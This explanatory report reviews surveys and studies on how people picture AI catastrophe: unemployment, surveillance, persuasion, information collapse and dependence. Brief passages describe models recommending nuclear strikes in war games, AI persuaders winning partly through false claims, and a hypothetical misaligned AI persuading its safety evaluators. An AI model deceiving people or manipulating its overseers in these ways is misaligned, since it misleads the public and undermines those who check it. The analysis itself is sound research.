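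The advice was also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and neither in others. Nuclear options made up 31% of answers when the model was advising North Korea and 10% when it was advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy, and Jensen and colleagues don't treat it as proof of bias.

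The language a model reasons in can affect whether it recommends a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models play a game between two invented countries, only one of which had nuclear weapons. Launching them destroyed the other country and won the game. The situation at the final decision was identical except for the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

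Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. This seriously limits what such experiments can show, because a model that fires in a game where firing wins may be playing well, and its choice is weak evidence of what it would do with real missiles. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say whether experts would have been calmer or more consistent than the models.

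The experiments are mainly relevant to the risk that an AI gives bad advice and to what might happen after people hand it control. They do not test whether an AI could break into a launch system or deceive two governments into a war. They also do not show whether a president would follow a model's advice, which matters at least as much as the advice itself.

### What governments have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed countries have promised, in varying words, to leave any decision to fire nuclear weapons to people: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list. Jensen and colleagues take this count from the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which the association last reviewed in July 2026.

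The United States, Britain and France jointly committed in 2022 to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese leaders affirmed the principle together in November 2024. In February 2026, a senior US defense official told the Washington Post that keeping a human in the loop was still the department's policy, according to *Nuclear command and control*, a copy of a Wikipedia article on Kris Yotam's wiki. *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (News India Times, 2026) reports that India repeated its support for leaving these decisions to humans at the United Nations on October 19. Pravda.Ru, citing the South China Morning Post, describes talks on the subject between the United States, China and Russia around a summit in Shenzhen in November.

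These promises mostly address handing the launch decision to AI. A president who launched nuclear weapons because of a false warning would not break any of them, since a human would have made the decision. The promises are also hard to verify, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the software that controls them.

Nuclear-armed countries have been reluctant to accept rules that others write. In December 2025, according to Pravda.Ru, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution calling for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed country supported it. A year later, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal at a UN conference. WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* reports that their declaration also covered AI in early warning systems. All nine nuclear-armed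 countries boycotted the conference.

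## Mass unemployment as what people mean by catastrophe

Mass unemployment would take years, whereas a nuclear war could be over in a day. It also wouldn't require anyone to attack anyone. Companies would replace people with AI because it was cheaper, and each replacement could be a sensible business decision.

Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. In the version carried by Boston 25 News, he imagines self-driving trucks running on the highway around the clock, loading and unloading. Theusch, who also cited *Terminator* in the AP-NORC poll, said people relate to the film, but he could see the trucks happening.

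### From lost jobs to a catastrophe

Theusch's trucks are only the beginning of a pathway. A fuller version goes like this:

1. AI systems do much of the work that people do now, for less money.
2. Jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.
3. Incomes fall, and so does the tax revenue that pays for unemployment benefits.
4. Poverty spreads. People riot, or the few who own the AI systems end up running the country.

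The speed of the second step matters a great deal. Suppose a country has 100 million jobs, and each year AI eliminates 4 million while 3 million new ones appear. After ten years, 90 million jobs are left, which is a severe slump. If AI eliminates 10 million a year instead, and 3 million still appear, only 30 million are left. A pollster would record both expectations as "fewer jobs".

The story becomes catastrophic at the third step, and only if governments let it. Profits would presumably rise as companies stopped paying wages, so a government could tax them and give the money to people who had lost their jobs. Those people might be bored or miserable, but they wouldn't go hungry. A full account would have to explain why no government did this, or why the money wasn't enough.

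Most polls ask only about the second step, so they can't show how many people go further. Many may think no further than the job itself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in focus groups for the Seismic Foundation, a campaigning nonprofit, cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This suggests they had a personal setback in mind, since retraining would be little use in an economy with no jobs to train for.

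Many people expect the benefits of AI to go to a few. In June 2026, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents thought AI was unlikely to benefit everyone economically, according to YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*. Such inequality is part of the fourth step, but a country can be very unequal without collapsing.

### A catastrophe or the nearest harm

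Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% did. In a May poll by CBS News (2026) and YouGov, 65% expected a decrease, 18% an increase and 17% no effect. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 71% of adults in a June Pew survey expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup (2026) also found that more people expected job losses than in past years.

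The polls differ more on the share of optimists. Only 5% of Pew's respondents expected more jobs, compared with 18% in the CBS poll. Pew offered a "not sure" answer, which 14% chose. CBS reports no such answers, so some of its undecided respondents may have picked "increase" instead. Pew also asked about the next 20 years, while CBS specified no period.

The two polls also differ on age. In CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026), younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. In Pew's survey a month later, 73% of adults under 30 expected fewer jobs, about the same share as those aged 30 to 64, compared with 63% of those 65 and over.

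People are much less alarmed about their own families. When YouGov asked people in June how worried they were about AI's effect on the jobs they and their families depended on, 25% were very worried, 26% somewhat, 25% slightly and 24% not at all. Someone who expected the whole economy to collapse could hardly expect their own family to be unaffected, so most people who expect fewer jobs probably have something milder in mind. The comparison is rough, though, because a retired couple living on a pension may not depend on anyone's job.

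*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, conducted in late September and published in October. About eight in ten thought the government should prioritize protecting American workers, and about the same share wanted it to keep AI under human control. These similar shares don't show that people think losing jobs is as bad as losing control of AI, because respondents could call both very important, and most people would want to protect workers from an ordinary recession too.

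A 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll came closer to asking about a catastrophe. Trippenbach and his colleagues cite its finding that 71% of Americans were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. The word "permanently" rules out a slump that ends after a few years, though a respondent could have been thinking of translators who never translate again but find other work.

In its September poll, CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Yet more workers thought AI would make their own jobs easier than harder.

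### Why few people give jobs as their main reason

When pollsters supply a list of harms, job losses come near the top. In the ABC poll, 65% called them a high risk, second only to hacking. But few people mentioned jobs when Pew asked them to explain their fears in their own words. In a June 2025 survey, 57% of adults rated AI's risks to society as high or very high (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Pew asked about half of them, 1,515 people, for their main reason. Only 9% mentioned job loss, equivalent to about 5% of all adults, and the same share mentioned AI taking over (Pew Research Center, 2025).

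Much of the gap comes from asking people for a main reason instead of a rating for every harm. Pew could count an answer in several categories, but one that mentions only lazy thinking can't count toward job loss. The 16% who gave no answer explain very little of the gap, since leaving them out raises the 9% only to about 11%.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Shortly before asking for reasons, Pew had asked everyone how concerned they were that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own. The most common reasons people then gave were about this kind of loss. None of the published earlier questions mentioned jobs. In 2021, by contrast, job loss was among the top reasons for concern about AI in Pew's research, according to McClain and Park.

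The phrase "for society" could also have steered people away from mentioning jobs. A bookkeeper who is afraid of losing her job may see that as a personal problem and name something broader when asked about society. So the 9% figure probably understates how many people worry about jobs. It is better evidence that few of those who see high risks in AI are thinking mainly of unemployment.

### What headlines about extinction do to other worries

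Critics of extinction warnings often say that the warnings distract people from present harms such as job losses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. A control group read nothing. The other participants each read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI as an existential threat, its present harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same for each group.

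Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. The table shows how the headlines about existential threats changed their ratings. Asterisks mark results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the large number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
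| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance. Even the clearest effect is small, since 0.28 is 7% of the scale's range.

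Only the −0.42 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the third and largest experiment. The results are fairly good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people care less about present harms. But the article reports job loss together with biased decisions and misinformation as immediate harms, so it could have missed a small change in worry about jobs alone. The experiments also can't show whether talk of extinction diverts research money or regulators' attention, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

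The impact ratings reveal more about what people count as a catastrophe. In the third experiment, people thought existential harm was less likely than immediate harm, but they rated the impact of the two about the same. They probably gave a high score to anything serious, rather than believing that losing jobs or facing biased software would be about as bad as a threat to humanity's existence.

A picture caption in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* makes the stronger claim that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. The experiments show that people think immediate harms are more likely than apocalyptic ones. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which also favored present harms.

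### Jobs as a campaign message

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Across the five countries, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while 60% of students were concerned that they would struggle to find work. People in the focus groups often talked about respect and about being replaceable, which suggests that some of the fear is about status rather than income, and even a generous unemployment benefit would do little to ease that part of it.

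The public ranked AI below problems such as war, climate change and unemployment. Some people who fear that AI will take their jobs may have counted that fear under unemployment. AI may also have risen on such lists since then. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports a newer survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, in which just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years.

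In October 2025, Trippenbach and his colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time, so a typical respondent saw each message about three times.

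Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall but fourth of six among 18-to-24-year-olds, although the paper's summary says it came last in every demographic group.

Each theme had only three messages, so one unusual message could change that theme's score a lot. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real. The method also produces only relative scores, so the existential messages could have persuaded many people and still come last.

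Trippenbach and his colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms, because public pressure over jobs and children could lead to rules that also reduce the larger risks. The original survey had roughly the same purpose, since Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) presents it as a way to identify the groups closest to taking civic action. The advice to campaigners may well be right, but a message that gets people to sign a petition need not match the catastrophe they imagine. Someone who pictures killer robots might still prefer a petition about jobs because it is less embarrassing to support publicly.

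The poor result for inequality is perhaps more informative. Inequality comes later in the unemployment story, when a few owners have most of the money. If people usually thought that far ahead, messages about inequality might have done nearly as well as those about jobs. Instead they were among the least persuasive, although people aged 25 to 34 responded to them more than to any other theme.

### What has happened to jobs so far

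The evidence up to late 2026 fits the first step of the pathway better than the second. The Next Web (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft cut a combined 23,000 jobs on a single day in April, both citing AI investment. It also counts more than 96,000 job cuts in the technology industry in the year to that point. These cuts matter a great deal to the people affected, but they are small relative to a US workforce of more than 160 million. Layoffs made to pay for data centers are a result of AI, but they don't show that AI is doing the work of the people laid off.

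Young workers may be the first to feel a real effect. Trippenbach and his colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues as a sign that AI was affecting entry-level work. An August 2026 update by the same research group found no widespread displacement, but in the jobs most exposed to AI, employment among 22-to-25-year-olds was 19% below that of their peers. This gap doesn't measure unemployment, because some young workers may have found jobs in other fields.

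McClain and Park cite economists who warn that AI threatens jobs and others who argue that it creates them. History supports the optimists, since earlier machines destroyed many jobs and people found new ones. Cheaper goods left customers with money to spend on other things, which created jobs providing them.

Optimists can also argue that people would keep some jobs even if AI were better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs the secretary, because an hour she spends typing is an hour she can't spend on surgery. The argument depends on the surgeon's time being scarce. Many AI researchers expect that a company whose AI system could do both jobs would run a second copy for the typing. If copies were cheap enough, the secretary could keep her job only by accepting a wage too low to live on.

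That is still some way from everyone losing their jobs. If Lee is right that useful robots are decades away, plumbers and nurses would have work long after accountants had lost theirs, though the accountants might then retrain and compete with plumbers for jobs.

### Losing work and losing political power

The expert argument closest to the public's fourth step is that people could lose influence over governments that no longer need them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers and police. This gives even people without money some influence, because they can strike or refuse to obey. If AI did the work and companies that owned AI paid nearly all the taxes, a strike would hurt only the strikers. With automated weapons, a ruler wouldn't need soldiers' loyalty either. People might still have the vote, but they would have little power to make the government accept the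 result. The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment* sets out a broader version of this argument.

Oil-rich countries offer a partial comparison. Governments in several Gulf states get most of their money from oil rather than from taxes on wages. Their citizens have little political power, but many live comfortably, so a loss of power need not bring poverty. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government no longer depends so heavily on taxing its people. But Norway still needed its people to work, so it never faced the full problem.

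### Whether a society could recover

Mass unemployment seems to be a different kind of harm from extinction because people can recover from it. By common estimates, about a quarter of American workers had no job in 1933, and within a decade almost everyone who wanted work could find it. Mass unemployment can still reasonably be called a catastrophe, since ten years of widespread hunger would be one even if conditions then improved.

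One reply is that recovery depends on people having the power to bring it about. In the 1930s, governments needed workers and answered to voters. If AI took over the work and people lost their influence, they could no longer force anyone to share the profits. The poverty could then last as long as the owners wanted it to. But this reply works only if AI replaces nearly everyone, because if half the workforce still had jobs, a general strike would bring the country to a halt.

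The other reply is that temporary unemployment can lead to permanent harm. Germany's unemployment rate was around 30% in 1932, and many historians think this helped bring the Nazis to power. Although the jobs came back within a few years, unemployment may have contributed to the deaths in the Second World War. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests more generally that existing AI could increase the risk of extinction from other sources, but it does not argue this about unemployment in particular. To end humanity, a depression would have to help cause something much worse than that war.

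## Surveillance, manipulation and the collapse of shared information

A government could make its citizens powerless without mass unemployment, by watching them so closely that they can't organize or by shaping what they believe while they still have jobs and votes.

Suppose a president who is about to lose an election sends soldiers to seize the ballot boxes. A teacher films them from her window and wants to organize a protest. AI could help the president stop her in several ways.

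In the surveillance scenario, the police stop a protest before it starts. The government already collects phone locations, camera footage and private messages. AI systems search all of it for people likely to cause trouble, which no human police force could do. A teacher writes to a friend about soldiers, and that evening the police are at her door. After a few such arrests, her neighbors keep their opinions to themselves, so the next would-be organizer can't find out who agrees with him.

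With manipulation, the police can leave her alone because hardly anyone wants to join her. Most people in the country get their news from a chatbot run by a company that is friendly with the president. The chatbot tells one neighbor that the opposition stuffed the ballot boxes, and tells another, who owns a shop, that unrest would ruin his business. Both think they have made up their own minds.

In the information collapse scenario, she posts her video and nobody believes it. Convincing fakes have been easy to make for years, and people have fallen for them so often that they now dismiss anything they didn't see themselves. The president only has to call the video a fake. For the same reason, courts can no longer rely on recordings, the losing side rejects every election result, and people ignore a flood warning because the last one was a hoax.

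Each pathway also has an everyday version. An employer tracks a worker's phone, a chatbot talks a customer into a subscription he doesn't need, or a caller uses a copy of a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money. These can do serious harm, but victims can still go to the police, a newspaper or their member of parliament. In the catastrophic versions, victims can't get that help, because nobody can ever remove the government or because society can't agree on the facts it would need to act.

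### Which version the surveys measure

Chapman University in California has surveyed Americans about their fears since 2014. In spring 2026, corrupt government officials ranked first, feared by 61.1%. AI harming the political process ranked third, at 51.9%, AI hurting the economy seventh, at 49.7%, and government tracking of personal data eighth, at 48.9%. These figures come from the top ten as printed in *AI Just Cracked America’s Top 10 Fears (My Local Ones Differ)* (2026), an article by the local radio station KPQ.

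Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* notes that with about 1,200 respondents and a margin of error of nearly four points, the survey can't reliably order the fears ranked third to tenth.

AI also entered the top ten in large part because other fears declined. In Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), corrupt officials ranked first, with 69.1% of people "afraid or very afraid", and government tracking ranked tenth, with 52.7%. A fear shared by 51.9% would have missed the 2025 top ten. Popular Science says that Chapman first asked about AI in 2026, but the 2025 survey already asked about AI replacing people in the workforce, which 49.2% feared, almost the same share as now fears AI hurting the economy.

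The journalist David Brancaccio, in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*, interprets the two results as worry about the whole system rather than about losing one's own job to robots. That seems right but incomplete. "Harming the political process" could mean a faked video of a candidate, AI companies paying for campaigns, or the end of free elections, and only the last of these is a catastrophe.

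*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a smaller survey that asked about these harms in more detail. It was done for the website Clearer Thinking, with 403 Americans recruited online in October 2025. They rated 16 concerns about AI, one at a time and in random order, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation ranked first, followed by scams and manipulation, and then authoritarian control. Job losses came fourth, close enough to overlap with the top three. Those three scored clearly higher than concentration of power, in fifth place, and everything below it. Superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything) ranked only thirteenth.

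The sample probably knew more about AI than the public does, since 74% claimed at least moderate knowledge. People who worried about one item tended to worry about the others too, so the ranking doesn't divide them into camps. A single general level of concern accounted for about half of the variation in the answers.

The definitions participants read are more specific than Chapman's wording, but some combine the everyday version with the catastrophic one. The table shows what we can and can't learn from each item. It includes a question from Fox News' *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, which reports a poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026.

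| Survey item | Result | Version it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News: AI hurts people's privacy | 63% (13% said it helps) | Mostly everyday |
| Chapman University: government tracking of personal data | 48.9% | Either, and the item doesn't mention AI |
| Chapman University: AI harming the political process | 51.9% | Either |
| Travis M.: scams and manipulation of individuals | 2nd of 16 | Everyday; the examples are faked voices, fraudulent messages and personalized marketing |
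| Travis M.: misinformation | 1st of 16 | Either; the definition runs from deepfakes to "undermining public trust and democratic processes" |
| Travis M.: authoritarian control | 3rd of 16 | Close to catastrophic; it mentions suppressing freedoms "on a massive scale" but not how long this lasts |
| Travis M.: concentration of power | 5th of 16 | Close to catastrophic, with the same gap |

People ranked authoritarian control third, above autonomous killer drones, which came sixth. This is the best sign here that many people take something like the catastrophic version seriously. Still, someone could be extremely concerned about such a regime in China without ever having imagined one at home, or could imagine one at home that falls after ten years.

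None of the items measures whether respondents think people could recover. A pollster could ask, "If AI helped a government like this take power in your country, do you think people would be able to remove it within fifty years?" Ratings also don't show what people would bring up themselves. When Pew asked those who saw high risks in AI for their main reason, 18% raised false information without prompting, but their answers don't show how far they think the damage would go.

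The Clearer Thinking study also tested whether a fuller story makes people more worried. About half the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, while the others also read a longer description with examples. The description of authoritarian control covered most of a pathway, including cameras that recognize faces in the street and software that reads private messages to find people with dissenting ideas. Across all 16 concerns, the longer descriptions raised the average rating by 0.14 on a 0-to-4 scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People may have already pictured most of this, or rated the topic and paid little attention to the story.

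### Whether surveillance could keep a government in power for good

Specialists who worry about AI and dictatorship tend to focus on how long such a regime would last. Dictatorships have always ended eventually, so anyone who expects a permanent one has to explain what AI would change.

In his 2008 essay *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was the main weakness of totalitarian governments. After Stalin and Mao died, their less committed successors relaxed the system. Freer and richer countries nearby also showed people that life could be different. Other dictatorships have fallen to revolts, coups or foreign armies.

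AI might help a ruler with several of these problems. Automated monitoring could catch the organizers of a revolt early and watch generals as easily as teachers. Succession looks harder, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that very advanced AI could solve that too. A regime could build its founder's aims into AI systems, keep many copies so that no accident destroyed them all, and have them enforce the rules long after his death. This goes well beyond anything the surveys describe. It would also require AI far more capable and reliable than street surveillance software, and if the founder's engineers got his aims slightly wrong, the regime would preserve the mistake.

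Surveillance alone has a mixed record of keeping governments in power. By common estimates, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and at least 170,000 informants in the 1980s, or roughly one employee or informant for every 60 people. The government fell even though they knew a great deal about the opposition. When some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig in October 1989, armed police and soldiers were waiting nearby, but nobody ordered them to shoot.

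Even a government that sees everything can't make dissent impossible unless someone is willing to punish the dissenters. Police officers sometimes refuse, partly because they have relatives who protest. If AI also controlled the weapons, as in the story where a ruler no longer needs loyal soldiers, that check would disappear. People who fear the cameras but assume that human police will always stand behind them are imagining a dictatorship whose police could still refuse orders.

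AI surveillance doesn't have to work very well to silence people. A democratic government that used AI to find terrorists would be embarrassed if most of the people it arrested were innocent. A dictator might not care, because wrongful arrests frighten people too. A teacher who doesn't know what the software is looking for may decide to write nothing.

### How well AI persuades people

Catastrophe through manipulation depends on AI being good at changing people's minds. *Artificial Influence* (2023) gives several reasons to expect this. An AI system can write many possible replies and choose the most persuasive. It has no reputation to protect and doesn't get tired or impatient. It can also learn from its conversations with other people, and each conversation costs very little.

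The best test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people who were the targets of persuasion.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with either a person or a commercial AI model, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. A typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

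The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the top performers in a tournament with 1,154 entrants, 56 elite debaters, and professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. All but the ordinary recruits had an incentive to try hard, because they competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

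| Human persuaders | Shift toward the proposal, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

No individual human persuader outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain. Among participants who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the kind of persuader.

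Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters used more facts afterward, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

The AI lost its lead when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. With the limits in place, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made far fewer factual claims, about 12 in a conversation instead of 37. This suggests that the AI won mainly by saying more, and that its individual arguments weren't much better. Matching some of the world's best debaters is still remarkable, especially for software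 that can hold a million conversations at once.

Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people who had heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

The fourth experiment used real money. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI an extra 21.3 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. The AI clearly raised more, but the multiple is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

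### How much persuasion would last, and how far it would reach

In September 2026, 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their proposals again, five to ten months after the conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

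About six-sevenths of the AI's effect had therefore disappeared. The remaining effect is small but probably real, although the researchers had planned only the main experiments in advance, not this follow-up.

The effect would probably also be smaller outside an experiment. The participants had volunteered and were paid to chat, whereas a stranger who sends people 294-word messages about housing policy will usually get no reply. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce elsewhere. They also cite 59 randomized experiments in which political advertisements had only small effects, and note that how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

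If a campaign got 5% of voters into a long conversation with its AI, and the AI changed how 2 in every 100 of them voted, one vote in a thousand would change. That would matter only in an extremely close race. But if every voter had such a conversation, 2% of all votes would switch sides, changing the gap between the candidates by four points, which is more than the margin in many national elections.

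A popular chatbot already reaches a large share of voters, whereas a campaign would struggle to reach them all. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots each week, and some of them ask about politics. They start the conversation themselves, so nobody has to get their attention first. They also come back, and the effect of a single conversation, measured months later, may be a poor guide to the effect of a year of daily conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the questions for future research. Repetition could sustain the persuasive effect, or people could get used to the chatbot's arguments and stop listening.

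A rival candidate could use AI persuasion too. If both candidates had equally good AI, much of the effect would cancel out, as it does when both buy advertisements. Cheap persuasion might even help small charities compete with rich ones. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even with equal access, the companies that supply the AI would still have a lot of power, because they can decide which positions their models will generate arguments for.

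That is close to the concentration of power that came fifth in the Clearer Thinking study, and it fits the chatbot in the teacher's country better than large numbers of fake accounts run from abroad do. An AI system whose goals differ from its developers' could also use the same skill on its own initiative, to persuade the people responsible for checking whether it is safe. It would have to persuade only a few of them, and only until they had made one decision, so the fading of persuasion over time that protects an electorate would offer much less protection.

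The evidence supports moderate worry about AI's effect on elections. AI can change people's minds for a while when they give it their attention, but a shift of 1.9 points on a 100-point scale is far from making voters permanently believe whatever a chatbot's owner wants.

### What would have to fail before people trusted nothing

The misinformation item in the Clearer Thinking study covers both manipulation and information collapse, although the two fears involve opposite problems with trust. In a collapse, people believe too little. Manipulation works only on people who believe what they read, so a persuasive chatbot would have little effect in a country where nobody trusted anything.

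In the persuasion experiments, people were too trusting. They accepted false claims along with true ones and felt that they had learned something. This suggests that people are vulnerable to manipulation, but it doesn't show that they are coming to distrust everything. For shared information to collapse in that way, people would also have to discover how often they had been fooled and respond by rejecting everything, including what is true.

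People might respond to fake videos in other ways. When forgers copied banknotes, banks made the notes harder to copy and shops learned which ones to check, so money stayed in use. If a quarter of all notes were fake, shops would probably stop taking cash and ask for cards. Similarly, people who can't judge a video by looking at it can ask who published it, and a newspaper that has been right for decades becomes more valuable when other sources are doubtful.

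Courts worked for centuries without recordings, relying on witnesses and developing cross-examination to deal with those who lied. Without video evidence, some guilty people would go free and some innocent people would be convicted, but trials would go on. Fake videos would disrupt flood warnings even less if the warnings arrive through an official system that outsiders can't easily imitate. A hoax sent through that system would do much more damage than a large number of fake videos.

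Elections are more exposed. Officials can count paper ballots correctly whatever is on the internet, but the result settles the election only if the losing side accepts it. Many people reject results even without AI-generated fakes, usually because a politician they trust has told them to. More fakes would add false evidence for rejecting a result, though it is hard to say how many more people they would convince.

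A flood of fakes would not make a whole society unable to act on facts unless the institutions that vouch for information also failed or people stopped believing them. AI could contribute to that, for instance by making it easy to produce false scandals about every judge and editor in the country, but so could ordinary corruption, which Americans told Chapman they fear more.

The harm could also be less evenly spread than people usually imagine. When people fall back on official sources, they trust those who speak for them more than a stranger with a phone. In a country with independent courts and newspapers, the teacher could take her video to a reporter, who would find other witnesses and check the street. But where the president controls the newspapers, the official source is the president, who denies that the soldiers were there.

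## Dependence and the gradual loss of human ability

A society could also lose control of its affairs without a president trying to take it away. People would hand AI one task after another because it did the work well, until they could no longer manage without it.

Suppose operators at a town's waterworks test the water and decide how much chlorine to add. The water company buys an AI system that does this slightly better. For the first year the operators check every dose. They hardly ever find a mistake, so they start checking one in fifty. After five years they are slow at the calculation and unsure of their answers, and when their figure differs from the system's, they assume they are wrong. Newer staff have never set a dose by hand. When the system makes a serious mistake, nobody on duty can spot it, and nobody can run the plant without it.

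Each step is reasonable, and nobody chooses to become dependent. The town loses a skill, but it still has clean water and comes to no harm unless the system fails or does something people object to.

### Individual and collective enfeeblement

The town could lose several things as it comes to depend on the software. The operators lose individual skill. New staff lose a relationship with an older colleague, because they ask the software the questions they would once have spent a year asking him. When he retires, the company loses institutional know-how that a training course can't restore, such as what he knew about the old pipe under the school. The town loses collective control if it votes to get rid of the system and can't, because nobody else can run the plant or because the system's owner ignores the vote.

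Enfeeblement is individual when a person can no longer do something, and collective when a whole society can't do it or no longer has a say in it. Almost everyone can lose an ability without the society losing it. Most people in rich countries couldn't grow enough food to live on, but they still eat because farmers can. People can also collectively lose control of their society without becoming less intelligent, if those who run it no longer have any reason to listen to them.

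### What Pew found in June 2025

Loss of ability is the most common reason Americans give for thinking AI risky, according to a Pew survey of 5,023 US adults by Kennedy and colleagues, conducted from June 9 to 15, 2025. Pew recruits its panel by writing to randomly chosen addresses, but the overall response rate was only 3% after accounting for people who had refused to join or later dropped out, so the results depend heavily on weighting.

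The table shows the most common reasons given by the 57% who rated AI's risks to society as high or very high. It includes the narrower codes from the full Pew Research Center (2025) results.

| Main reason | Share | What people mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Eroded human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, thinking less or laziness (22%); education and art (4%); becoming less human (3%); social connection (2%); creativity (1%) |
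| Less accurate information | 18% | Telling what is real (11%); misinformation (6%); AI's mistakes (3%) |
| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over (9%); no control over AI (8%) |
| Malicious use, such as scams and hacking | 11% | – |

Pew grouped its narrow codes into broader categories and counted each answer only once per category, even if it had several codes, so the codes in the first row add up to more than 27%. Pew's report doesn't include a figure for how often coders agreed, and an answer like "AI is making us helpless" could go under either dependence or control.

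The 27% is equivalent to about 15% of all adults, and Pew's earlier question about declining abilities may have inflated it somewhat. In response to that question, 51% were extremely or very concerned that AI would make people worse at doing things on their own, and another 31% were somewhat concerned.

Pew also asked everyone how AI would affect four particular abilities.

| Ability | Worse | Better | Neither | Not sure |
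|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking creatively | 53% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Forming meaningful relationships | 50% | 5% | 25% | 20% |
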